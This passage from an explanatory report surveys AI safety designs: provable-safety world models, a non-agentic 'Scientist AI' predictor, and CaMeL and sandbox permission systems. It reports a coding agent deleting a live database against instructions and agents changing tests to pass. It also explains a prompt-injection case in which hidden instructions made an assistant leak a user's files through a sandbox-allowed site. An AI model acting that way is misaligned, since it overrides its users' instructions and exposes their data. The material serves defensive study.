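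If a model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a plan that is provably safe over n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of safety is 97% for 30 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The real risk may be much lower than this bound implies, but the proof can't establish that.

Critics say the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, accurate enough models must be possible. This last argument shows only that some system could have an accurate model, and people would still need one they could inspect and trust.

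Accurate predictions are not enough for safety either. Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue that a safe model must also rank policies in the right order. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) adds that errors in observation, memory or execution can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper, so its examples are mostly proposals rather than tests of the full approach. Requiring proof of safety would make some systems much less useful than others. A program that translates code from C to Rust would lose little if it had to prove that both versions behave the same. A household robot would have to refuse any task that the verifier could not prove safe, including many harmless ones.

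### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI, a powerful system that is not an agent. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has no goals, and it outputs only the probability that a statement is true. In principle, the data and starting assumptions determine one correct probability for each statement, which leaves no room for selecting an answer based on the effects it would have.

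Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a formal safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would label most of the training text as claims, such as "this author wrote that X", and have the system estimate separately whether X is true. The system should learn to explain what people write without adopting their goals. In their design, training must never reward the system for the consequences of its predictions, and a separate check uses the system's own estimates of harm to decide whether to release an answer.

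Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The researchers expect R to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards such coordination. Both arguments are reasonable, but the theorem doesn't give a value for R or C. The researchers also acknowledge that a predictor could hold beliefs it cannot express in words.

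The safety case also excludes misuse, malicious instructions hidden in the input, honest errors due to too little data, and agents that people build around the predictor. The last exclusion matters a great deal because a system that only gives probabilities can still be used to write a program. Someone could ask it how likely a skilled programmer would be to type each of 100 possible characters next, add the most likely one, and repeat. After 100,000 questions, they would have a program of 1,000 characters. Bengio and colleagues recognised this kind of risk in 2025 and suggested using another copy of the system to screen questions and answers.

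The 2026 paper gives requirements for the labelling step but no finished method, so nobody can yet measure how much usefulness the full design would lose. In the nearer term, LawZero, the non-profit developing Scientist AI, aims to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Canada and Germany have pledged LawZero up to $300 million, according to *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026). *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

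### Permissions and data flows

Designers can also restrict the software around the model without changing the model itself. This is particularly useful against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in 2025, divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts details, such as an address, from untrusted documents but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the source of each piece of data, and applies the designer's rules before every action.

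Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the person named in meeting notes. An attacker who has edited the notes can change the name but cannot add a step that deletes files, because the first model never reads the notes. A rule about who may receive the report can then stop it from going to the attacker. On AgentDojo, a collection of office-style tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much a restriction lowers a general-purpose agent's performance. The guarantees cover actions and data, so false information in the notes could still produce a false summary.

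AI companies use simpler limits in their coding agents. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes permission rules that allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It also describes a sandbox in which the operating system limits the files and websites that commands can reach. OpenAI's Codex has a read-only mode, a full-access mode, and a mode that allows changes within the project folder but gives commands no network access by default.

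Such limits can make an agent more convenient to use. When Anthropic introduced its sandbox in October 2025, it reported 84% fewer approval requests in its own use, because the agent could work freely inside the boundary. A user who has to approve every command may also stop reading the requests.

### Instructions and enforcement

In 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database although its user had told it to change nothing. An agent without permission to write to that database could not have deleted it directly, however it interpreted the instruction. In *ImpossibleBench*, read-only access likewise blocked test changes that instructions had failed to prevent, but it left the other exploits available.

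Enforced limits can also have gaps. In another case from 2025, a security researcher showed that hidden instructions could make an AI assistant send a user's files to an attacker through a website that its sandbox allowed. The website belonged to the assistant's developer, and the attacker had an account there. The sandbox checked which site the data went to but not whose account received it. A stricter rule would have to check the account as well, or block the site and lose any legitimate work that depended on it.
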